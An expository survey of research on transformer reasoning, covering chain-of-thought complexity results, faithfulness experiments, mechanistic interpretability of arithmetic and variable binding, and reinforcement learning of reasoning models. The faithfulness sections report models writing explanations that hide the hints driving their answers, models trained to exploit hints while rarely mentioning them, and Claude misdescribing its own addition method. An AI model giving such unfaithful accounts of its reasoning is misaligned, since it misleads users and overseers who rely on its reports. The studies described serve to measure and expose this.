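In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied how writing tokens before answering changes which problems a transformer can solve. A transformer that must answer at once can only solve problems that split into many small pieces of work, whose results are combined in a fixed number of rounds. If it can first write a number of tokens that grows like some fixed power of the question's length, such as n² for a question of n tokens, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in "polynomial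 time", which means time that also grows like a fixed power of the length.

Formally, let CoT(t(n)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens first. With no written tokens, these problems all lie in a class called TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define TC⁰ by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows, while the number of gates grows polynomially. The gates compute NOT, AND, OR and majority. For transformers that write steps, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

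TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME*(t(n)² + n²)

TIME(t(n)) contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The asterisk allows for extra logarithmic factors. When t(n) is a polynomial, both ends of the formula give P, the class of polynomial-time problems, so CoT also gives P.

The proofs assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Attention is the mechanism by which one position draws on others, and the left half of the formula also needs an idealised kind that gives equal weight to some positions and none to the rest. The construction also stops a position from attending to itself and slightly generalises how the network rescales its numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a later proof that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited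 steps. The claim that steps add power rests on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody had proved it by August 2026.

### Following a series of swaps

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps the first and second, then the second and fifth, then the first and third, then the third and fifth. A model that writes down the order each time produces these lines:

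- A B C D E
- B A C D E
- B E C D A
- C E B D A
- C E A D B

Each line depends only on the line before it and one swap, so the work per line stays the same however many swaps there are. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a number of steps proportional to the length of the question is enough for any problem in which a system moves among a fixed number of states, such as the 120 possible orders of five cups.

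A model that must answer at once can take a shortcut by combining the first two swaps into one rearrangement and the next two into another, then combining the results. This takes two rounds for four swaps, ten for about a thousand and twenty for about a million. The number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, so a network with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few. If the usual conjectures are true, no other shortcut avoids this limit.

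However, this limit is high. If each round took four layers, a network with 80 layers could in principle follow a million swaps. The problems in GSM8K take two to eight steps, so the theorem doesn't explain why GPT-3 did so much better on them when it wrote the steps down. More probably, it had not learned in training to solve them in one pass.

### What is possible and what training finds

A theorem about what transformers can express shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. With only two cups, the final order depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. A transformer can work this out in one pass, and in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak set one's weights by hand so that it solved the equivalent problem at any length. But when Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on that problem (*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, 2022), the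 best one scored 52 per cent on sequences longer than those in training, where guessing would score 50.

This was one of 15 tasks on which they trained 20,910 networks. Training sequences had up to 40 symbols, and test sequences had 41 to 500. Some of the networks were recurrent and had an added memory, either a stack, where only the top item is accessible, or a tape, along which the network could move back and forth. The table gives each design's best percentage score on five tasks.

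| Task | Transformer | LSTM, a recurrent network | Recurrent with stack | Recurrent with tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 52.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reversing a string | 62.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Repeating a string | 52.8 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Binary addition | 54.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 |
| Sorting | 91.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

Delétang and colleagues counted accuracy of at least 90 per cent as success. By that measure, transformers succeeded on two of the 15 tasks and networks with a tape on 11. More training data did not help. The researchers suspect that positions beyond the fortieth produced activity inside the transformer unlike anything in training.

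These results favour Marcus's view that designers should build in some structure, since the networks succeeded only when they had a suitable memory. But the transformers in the main comparison could not read their own output, so they could not use written steps. A written chain of thought gives a transformer something like a tape, although the model can only add to the end of it. Each network in the comparison also learned a single task from scratch.

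### Do the worked examples have to be right?

If models learn how to reason from the worked examples in a prompt, bad examples should ruin their performance. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this on GPT-3 in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. In one of the original examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The altered steps are 42 − 32 = 10 (how many more chocolates the sister has than Leah), 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39, where the 6 is neither given in the problem nor derived from it.

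| Worked examples in the prompt | GSM8K problems solved (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 |
| Steps in scrambled order | 23.1 |
| Steps unrelated to the question | 11.0 |

Valid steps raised the score by 33 points and invalid ones by 24, about three quarters as much. To have this effect, the invalid steps had to be relevant to the question and in a sensible order. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that invalid examples made hardly any difference to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

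This experiment concerns the steps in the prompt, not the ones the model writes, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that the steps don't matter. When GPT-3 got the right answer from a prompt with invalid examples, the steps it wrote were nearly always sound. It could evidently solve such problems already, and the examples mainly indicated what sort of text to write, much as "Let's think step by step" does.

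### Can dots replace the steps?

A row of dots had not helped LaMDA in 2022, but it was still possible that some network could use meaningless tokens to calculate. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer with 34 million weights to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when each digit is added separately and carries are ignored. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10, which leaves 0 when the carry is dropped.

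With twelve numbers in the list, the network was right every time if it could produce dots before answering. Without dots it scored 66 per cent, close to guessing, even after five times as much training. The dots help because the network can add a different pair of numbers at each dot, in parallel, and then look for a third number that completes the sum. It learned to do this only when the training also included written solutions that split into parallel pieces, rather than solutions in which each step depended on the last.

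Dots can't replace written steps on every problem. They give the network more positions to compute at but no more layers, so a transformer with dots stays within TC⁰. It could not follow arbitrarily many swaps, because a dot does not record the order of the cups.

Larger models have since learned to use filler text to improve their answers without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by putting dots or a counting sequence between a question and its answer. On chains of simple equations, this raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36. DeepSeek V3 also improved from 54 to 72 per cent on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93.

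To test whether the network was calculating at the dots, researchers copied its stored activity at the dots from one equation problem into another with a different intermediate value. The first problem's answer rose from about 236th to about 15th in the model's ranking of likely tokens. It became the model's actual answer in 6 per cent of cases, so the dots carried only part of the calculation.

A model can therefore take several steps that its text does not show. This limits how far we can trust the text as a record of its reasoning, but it is also evidence against the idea that these models can combine steps only by writing symbols down and reading them back.

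### Shortened and corrupted chains

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of faithfulness. In the weaker sense, a chain is faithful if its steps and answer match the correct solution. In the stronger sense, the answer must depend on the steps, so that changing the steps changes the answer. If an experimenter changes the third line of the cup example from B E C D A to B E C A D, a model that works from the text will continue from the altered line, while one that has already worked out the answer from the question will ignore the change.

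In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) made this kind of change to chains written by an Anthropic model with 175 billion weights. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model correctly found that 7.2 per cent of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24 in its chain to 20, the model went on to calculate 6 per cent, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent.

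They also cut chains short after each sentence and asked for an answer. The table shows the average share of answers that changed, along with the model's accuracy, for four of the eight tasks. All figures are in per cent.

| Task | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Answers changed by cutting the chain | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 44 | 52 |
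| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 12 | 21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 2 | 7 |

On algebra questions, the model's answers depended heavily on the steps it wrote. On easy science questions, it almost always gave the same answer it would have given without them. On logic questions, its answers depended on the steps, but writing them did not make it more accurate. Rewording the steps made little difference to accuracy, so their benefit did not come from information hidden in the choice of words.

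An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. A model that keeps its answer after someone inserts a mistake into its written reasoning may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake, as a careful reasoner would.

On seven of the eight tasks, the largest model relied on its written steps less than a model with 13 billion weights did. Lanham and colleagues describe larger models as less faithful, but a simpler description is that they can answer more questions without working them out. An adult asked to show the working for 7 + 5 will write something, but the answer won't depend on it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) adds that weak models often favour a particular option, such as A, whatever the question. Correcting for this bias considerably changed how faithful the small models appeared.

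More recent work also suggests that the role of the steps depends on how much the model needs them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into chains and relates their effect to the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which models reported their reasoning more faithfully when they could not do the task without it. It also cites one in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), another study found that corrupting a step no longer has any effect after about 70 to 85 per cent of the chain.

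### Hints that go unmentioned

Even if the steps affect the answer, they may leave out something else that affected it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option in every worked example was A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong. In this and a related test, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

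One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the bias, the model wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. When the bias favoured the other answer, the model wrote that the phrase probably referred to American football or golf. These steps look like a justification for an answer the bias had already determined.

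In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. They then looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When Chen and colleagues rewarded models for exploiting a hint during training, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

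Young ran a similar test on twelve open models and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The rate depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases also gave overall rates up to 13 points apart. Reasoning models still seem to do better than ordinary ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that ordinary models rarely mentioned the cues that had influenced their answers.

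*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Omitting a hint is indeed different from inventing reasons. A student who overhears that the answer is 7 may then find a sound proof, and not mentioning the tip doesn't make the proof worse. But this defence works only for correct hints, because no sound derivation leads to a wrong answer. *CRoS* (2026) therefore uses only wrong hints, on open-ended questions that the model otherwise gets right. If the model adopts the wrong answer and presents a derivation, at least one step must be faulty or missing. An unmentioned hint is then much stronger evidence that the model made up reasons to fit the answer than it would be if the hint were correct.

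### Is a chain of thought only an imitation?

Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, argue that asking for steps makes a model imitate the form of reasoning. In their account, the phrase "step by step" makes the model likely to produce text like the worked solutions in its training data. Each step narrows down what can plausibly come next, and the text often ends at the right answer because similar texts did. By "true reasoning" they mean combining known rules in new ways, working with abstract variables, understanding causes, staying logically consistent and generalising to problems with a different structure.

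They present no experiments, and their account of how the steps help is compatible with reasoning. A child who learns long multiplication by imitating a teacher, and then applies it correctly to new numbers, has multiplied them. Their standard is also so demanding that a logic solver, a common example of a symbolic reasoner, would fail it because it understands nothing about causes.

Shao and Cheng predict that a model that can add by carrying digits would fail in a radically different number system, because it could not derive the rules from first principles. People couldn't derive them either, because the meaning of an unfamiliar numeral is a convention that someone has to explain. A fairer test would provide examples. GPT-4 improved in base 9 after seeing sixteen examples, which suggests that models can sometimes pass such a test.

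Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a similar claim in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They trained models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The training data consisted of strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate result.

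The models were right every time on combinations from training. But models that had practised replacing twice, replacing then moving, and moving then replacing got only 0.01 per cent of the solutions right when asked to move twice. They wrote the steps correctly and then gave the wrong answer. Models that had only practised replacing then moving always gave the right answer when asked to move then replace, but always wrote the wrong steps. The order does not affect the result (APPLE becomes CCYRN either way), so they could follow the order they had practised and still reach the right answer. Zhao and colleagues call chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

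They support this with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R_test and R_train are the average errors on test and training questions, B is the largest possible error on one question, n is the number of training examples, and Δ is the total variation distance between the test and training distributions. The theorem gives an upper limit on the error, so it cannot show that a model will fail. If the test questions never occur in the training distribution, Δ is 1 and the limit is above 2B. Since the average error cannot exceed B, the theorem is then consistent with any score from zero to perfect.

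The experiments are better evidence, at least for these models. The models failed to move twice, much as Lake and Baroni's first networks failed to jump twice, which shows that writing steps does not by itself make a network systematic. But some of the other tests required an operation that had never appeared in training, and no learner can carry out an instruction whose meaning it has no way to learn.

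The models' small size is a weak objection to the results, because Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern in models with up to 3 billion weights that they trained from scratch and in existing models with up to 14 billion that they fine-tuned. A better objection is that the training was narrow. Training on two operations does little to make a model learn a general way of combining operations, whereas ordinary text contains a huge variety of procedures. Lake and Baroni's later network did learn to combine new words once its training tasks varied enough. Zhao and colleagues also found that their models quickly learned a new combination when it made up only about 0.015 per cent of their further training data.

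### People also misreport their reasons

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. Turpin and colleagues found something very similar when the correct option was always A.

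So unmentioned hints, like the other errors that people and models share, don't show that models cannot reason. But the comparison with the shoppers is limited, because they were explaining a choice they had already made, while a model writes its reasoning before it answers and can use it to work out the answer. A person doing long multiplication on paper is a closer parallel to the algebra problems. If someone else changes a digit halfway through, the final product will usually be wrong, however the person explains their method.

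## What happens inside a network when it solves a problem?

A written explanation may be wrong about how a network reached its answer, but anyone with a copy of the network can record every number in its calculation. Working out what those numbers do is difficult, and is the aim of a field called mechanistic interpretability.

### Reading activity and changing it

The simplest method is to run many prompts, record the network's activity at one layer and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from that activity. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to study how a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights solved arithmetic problems. From the sixteenth layer onwards, a probe could predict the correct answer from the activity at the end of the prompt.

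A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. The first layer's activity contains both of the numbers in a sum, so a powerful enough probe could add them itself and appear to find the answer there. Even a simple probe can pick up a by-product that doesn't affect the network's answer, just as engine noise indicates a car's speed but muffling it doesn't slow the car.

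To support a causal claim, researchers must change the activity and see whether the output changes. In ablation, they set part of the activity to zero or to its average. In activation patching, they replace it with activity from another prompt, as in the experiment with dots and equations. Suppose a model answers 158 to "226 − 68 =" and 38 to "21 + 17 =". If copying one layer's activity from the second problem into the first moves the answer towards 38, the answer depends on something in that layer. Ablation is harder to interpret. Removing a part can break a network without showing what the part did, and it may have no effect if other parts do the same job.

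### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a single-layer transformer small enough to analyse almost completely. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which counting returns to 0 after 112, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 60 + 70 is 17. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

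The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on new ones, so it had memorised its answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

By then the network was adding angles. It turned each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represented the angle by its sine and cosine. It combined the angles for a and b using these identities:

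cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gave each possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum, 1, when c is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. For example, with k = 1, 60 and 70 correspond to 60/113 and 70/113 of a turn. They add up to one full turn plus 17/113 of another, which is the position of 17.

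One value of k would not separate the candidates well. With k = 1, the wrong answer 18 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 17. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers next to it would score about −2.

Regular waves in the weights and activity were the first evidence of this procedure, and ablation confirmed it. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else made them better. The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores.

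Nanda and colleagues also tracked the network's change from memorising answers to using a procedure. Early in training, removing the five frequencies did little harm because the network was relying on memorised answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them did steadily more harm, showing that the procedure was developing gradually even though accuracy on new pairs was still low. That accuracy improved suddenly afterwards, when a penalty on large weights had cleared away the memorised answers.

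This procedure is general only for a clock with 113 hours. The network also learns a separate position on the circle for each number, so a number absent from training would have no useful position, much as Marcus's network learned nothing from a digit that was always 0.

Nanda and colleagues found the same procedure in networks with more layers and with other clock sizes. They warn that larger models use more and bigger circuits, and that even this analysis took a lot of manual work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that different training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same task. A language model may not use the clock procedure even where it would fit. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using ordinary base-10 addition.

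Researchers can also miss a network's procedure by describing its activity in the wrong terms. Small transformers learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but their activity had seemed to be a disorderly mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) replaced each number with its discrete logarithm, the power to which one raises a fixed number to get it, and found that the activity was orderly and the networks had turned multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 3² is 2 and 3³ is 6. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds the exponents and gets 3⁵, which is 5.

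### Arithmetic by many small clues

Nikankin and colleagues found something much less tidy in language models, which pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text. They studied GPT-J, Pythia and two versions of Llama 3, the larger with 70 billion weights. The models had to complete problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps.

Patching showed that a few attention heads, the units that move information between positions, carried the numbers and the operation to the end of the prompt, and that neurons in the later layers then raised the scores of possible answers. When the researchers replaced all activity outside this circuit with averages, the smaller Llama kept 96 per cent of its performance. Only about 200 neurons in each later layer were needed to keep performance high.

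About 91 per cent of these neurons responded to a pattern a person can describe. One neuron was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. Each neuron whose pattern fits 226 − 68 makes 158 a little more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer.

If this account is right, disabling one heuristic should mainly affect the problems it covers. Accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. It did not fall further partly because other heuristics still favoured the right answer. Disabling several heuristics relevant to the same problem reduced accuracy more. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer that implemented such heuristics brought accuracy close to zero.

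Nikankin and colleagues place this "bag of heuristics" between memorisation and a robust algorithm. It goes beyond recalling stored sums, since each neuron contributes to many problems. Heuristics can form a general procedure if they fit together exactly, as in the multiplication example, but Llama's did not fit exactly. When Llama got a problem wrong, it still had plenty of relevant neurons, but they tended to raise the right answer's score slightly less than when it got a problem right.

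Pythia's heuristics developed gradually, and earlier versions of the model already depended on them. It showed no switch of method like the clock network's.

The finding held in all four models, but it covers a narrow kind of arithmetic. The researchers looked for the circuit only in problems the models got right. The models also read a number such as 226 as one token, which makes it harder to work digit by digit. A reasoning model that writes out a long multiplication may do something quite different. Given the discovery about modular multiplication, some of these separate heuristics may also be parts of a procedure nobody has recognised.

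### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced longer chains of steps in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they built an approximate copy of the model that uses 30 million "features" instead. A feature usually responds to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. They traced how features in the copy activated one another, then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing activity in Claude itself.

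Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Tracing its internal computation suggested that it used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin while also working out that Dallas is in Texas and then finding the capital of Texas.

The researchers tested the second path by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain this, so the intermediate fact affected the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude's answer was no longer a capital.

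Each step by itself is recall, but Claude used the result of the first step as the input to the second without writing it down. That is a small example of multi-step reasoning by the problem-solving standard. It is less clear whether the second step is a rule that works for any place. The researchers could also change the answer by inserting places that are not US states, but they sometimes had to activate the features for those places more strongly.

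Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. A parallel path determined that the sum ends in 5, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is another written explanation that doesn't match the process behind the answer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to explain addition from human explanations, whereas its way of adding was whatever proved useful in training.

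These paths resemble the heuristics in Llama, but they also include a small memorised table for single digits. Claude used this table in surprisingly varied places, so it had evidently learned something about addition that it could apply outside arithmetic questions. For example, the feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a list of academic references, just before the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998.

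The examples show what a commercial model can do, but not how often it works this way. Lindsey and colleagues chose cases they could explain, and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, it captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why information moves from one position to another.

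### Attention heads that handle variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested language models on the patterns Marcus used with infants, but built them from random tokens. A prompt might contain "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by "ks ixe". The pattern is ABA, so the next token should be "ks". Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, got 95 per cent of these problems right.

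The researchers found three kinds of attention head at work:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example. Their activity mostly reflects which earlier token the third one repeats, so it works like a variable, A or B.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the sequence of variables in the examples to predict the next variable, in this case A.
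3. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the token that A stands for in the current example, "ks", and raise its score.

The main test copied a head's activity at the final token between pairs of prompts such as "ga ti ga" and "ti ga ga". The final "ga" repeats the first token in the first prompt and the middle token in the second. Copying the activity would make no difference if the head encoded only the token, but for a small share of the heads, it moved the model's prediction towards the answer that the other pattern requires.

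Yang and colleagues showed by ablation that the model needs these heads for this task. As they disabled the heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least relevant heads in the same layers instead, they had to disable almost every head to get the same effect. The experiment does not measure how much of the model's behaviour the mechanism explains.

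Earlier research had found simpler "induction heads", which find a previous copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. This is literal pattern matching, and it cannot solve problems in which the tokens are new. The heads that Yang and colleagues found in the middle layers were mostly different from these. Together, the three kinds of head amount to a general procedure with variable binding, which is what Marcus said such tasks require.

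The procedure is only approximate, however, because the activity that represents A also contains some information about the particular token. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models reason better about some subjects than others, as people do in Wason's card test.

They found similar mechanisms on analogies between words and between strings of letters. Across 13 models, the evidence was strong in the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families but unclear in the older GPT-2. More recent papers report similar results. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, report that problems with the same rule produce similar activity in the middle layers even when they have no words in common. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes specialised heads that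 retrieve stated facts in logic problems.

A model can have the mechanism and still fail. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel traced the three stages in three model families and found them working before accuracy was high. Accuracy was 17 per cent with one example in the prompt, but it rose to 88 per cent when Wessel copied in activity from a prompt with a different number of examples. GPT-4's improvement in base 9 after it saw worked examples may have a similar explanation.

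### Where do the variables come from?

Engineers did not design these heads, but the transformer they designed already has a way to compare tokens. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained small networks on the ABA and ABB task, varying both the networks' design and their training data.

They tested each network by subtracting the average activity for one pattern from its activity at the third token of the example and adding the average for the other. If the network represents the pattern separately from the tokens, its answer should switch to the one the other pattern requires. The table shows how often the answer switched in transformers.

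| What varied in training | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | 200: almost never | 100,000: 100 per cent |
| Number of different tokens | 50: never | 500 or more: nearly always |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5 per cent | 10: 95 per cent |

With 100 tokens and two rules, the networks solved new problems but rarely switched. Li and Webb conclude that the networks relied on statistics about individual tokens. These networks also developed the symbolic mechanism, but only after much longer training, a delay that resembles grokking.

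The design of the network mattered much less. A plain multilayer perceptron, the kind of network that turned 1111 into 1110, has no attention, but it switched every time in all five runs. It needed about twice as much training as the transformer. Li and Webb also trained perceptrons on data in which every token appeared only as A or only as B, then tested them with the roles reversed. With 10,000 tokens, the perceptrons made no mistakes.

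This shows that such networks can learn to use a familiar item in a role it has never had. It doesn't refute Marcus's point about an input that is always zero, because every token appeared somewhere in training. The experiments are also small, and the transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages that Yang and colleagues found. The transformers used another mechanism to apply the rule to tokens that were new to the role.

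Smolensky has meanwhile returned to the question he left open in 1990, whether networks can learn representations like his tensor products by themselves. He is one of the authors of McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, who approximated a network's internal activity by the formula

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The sum is Smolensky's original one, which binds each filler f to its role r. W stretches and rotates the result, and b shifts it. When the researchers replaced the network's activity with the formula's output and let the remaining steps run, the network behaved largely as before. They found this structure in three kinds of small network and in seven language models.

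The researchers could also edit the structure. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object, and the network then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula even worked for combinations they had left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network could have this kind of systematicity only if someone arranged for it.

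The formula describes how the network represents a structure, but it doesn't settle Marcus's question of whether later layers process the parts by rules.

### What would learned symbols mean for each side?

Yang and colleagues think their findings count against the claim, which they attribute to Marcus and others, that networks need innate symbol processing. They think the findings also support Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that some form of symbol processing is necessary. Both sides of the 2022 argument over learned and built-in symbols can therefore cite these findings about attention heads.

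There is strong evidence that networks don't need built-in symbols, at least for simple rules. Training produced variable-like activity in language models, and Li and Webb's perceptrons show that a transformer's attention is not essential for it. Building symbols in may still let a network learn from fewer examples. People can pick up the ABA pattern from a couple of examples, while Li and Webb's transformers needed about 100,000 before the symbolic mechanism was fully reliable.

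The evidence that symbols are necessary is weaker. Ablation shows that Llama depends on these heads, but another network might solve the same problems differently. Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies did, as long as the tokens kept their usual roles. They failed when training had tied every token to one role and the test reversed those roles. Symbols, or something close to them, may therefore be necessary for certain kinds of generalisation but not for every correct answer. In arithmetic, the clock network handles all its pairs by adding angles, and it is hard to find anything like a written rule in that method.

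The answer also depends on how strictly one defines "symbol". Llama's variables keep traces of the tokens they stand for, so they meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard only approximately. Under a looser standard they would count as symbols, but the claim that reasoning needs symbols would then be less informative.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, says these findings motivate neurosymbolic frameworks. But the structure appeared without symbolic components, so it is an odd reason to add them. The structure's imperfections are a better reason, because a network that mixes a variable with its value may apply a rule differently to different tokens, while a logic solver applies it the same way every time.

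## Do reasoning models fail once a puzzle is hard enough?

The models of 2022 learned to write out their reasoning from text written by people. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had also trained to reason by trial and error, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1. Researchers soon tested such models on puzzles that get harder with each added piece, and found sizes at which the models stopped solving them.

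### Learning from answers that a program can check

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the training works. The model writes a solution to a question, and a program checks it. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one. In programming, it runs the model's code on test cases. The reward r is 1 if the solution passes and 0 if it fails, and training adjusts the weights θ to increase the average reward:

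J(θ) = E[r]

The average covers all the training questions and the solutions the model tends to write for them. Nobody has to write out or mark the steps.

In a common version of the method, the model attempts each question several times and the program compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes everything in the two right attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and everything in the six wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

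The checker is usually a conventional program, so symbol manipulation shapes the network during training even if the finished model runs without it.

### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

Training can only reward solutions that the model already sometimes writes, so it might add nothing new. Yue and colleagues tested this with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (1 − 0.98¹²⁸).

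Researchers compared open models before and after reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of them found at least one sound chain of thought.

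Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already write, but also makes it lose the ability to write some others. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, enabled it to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

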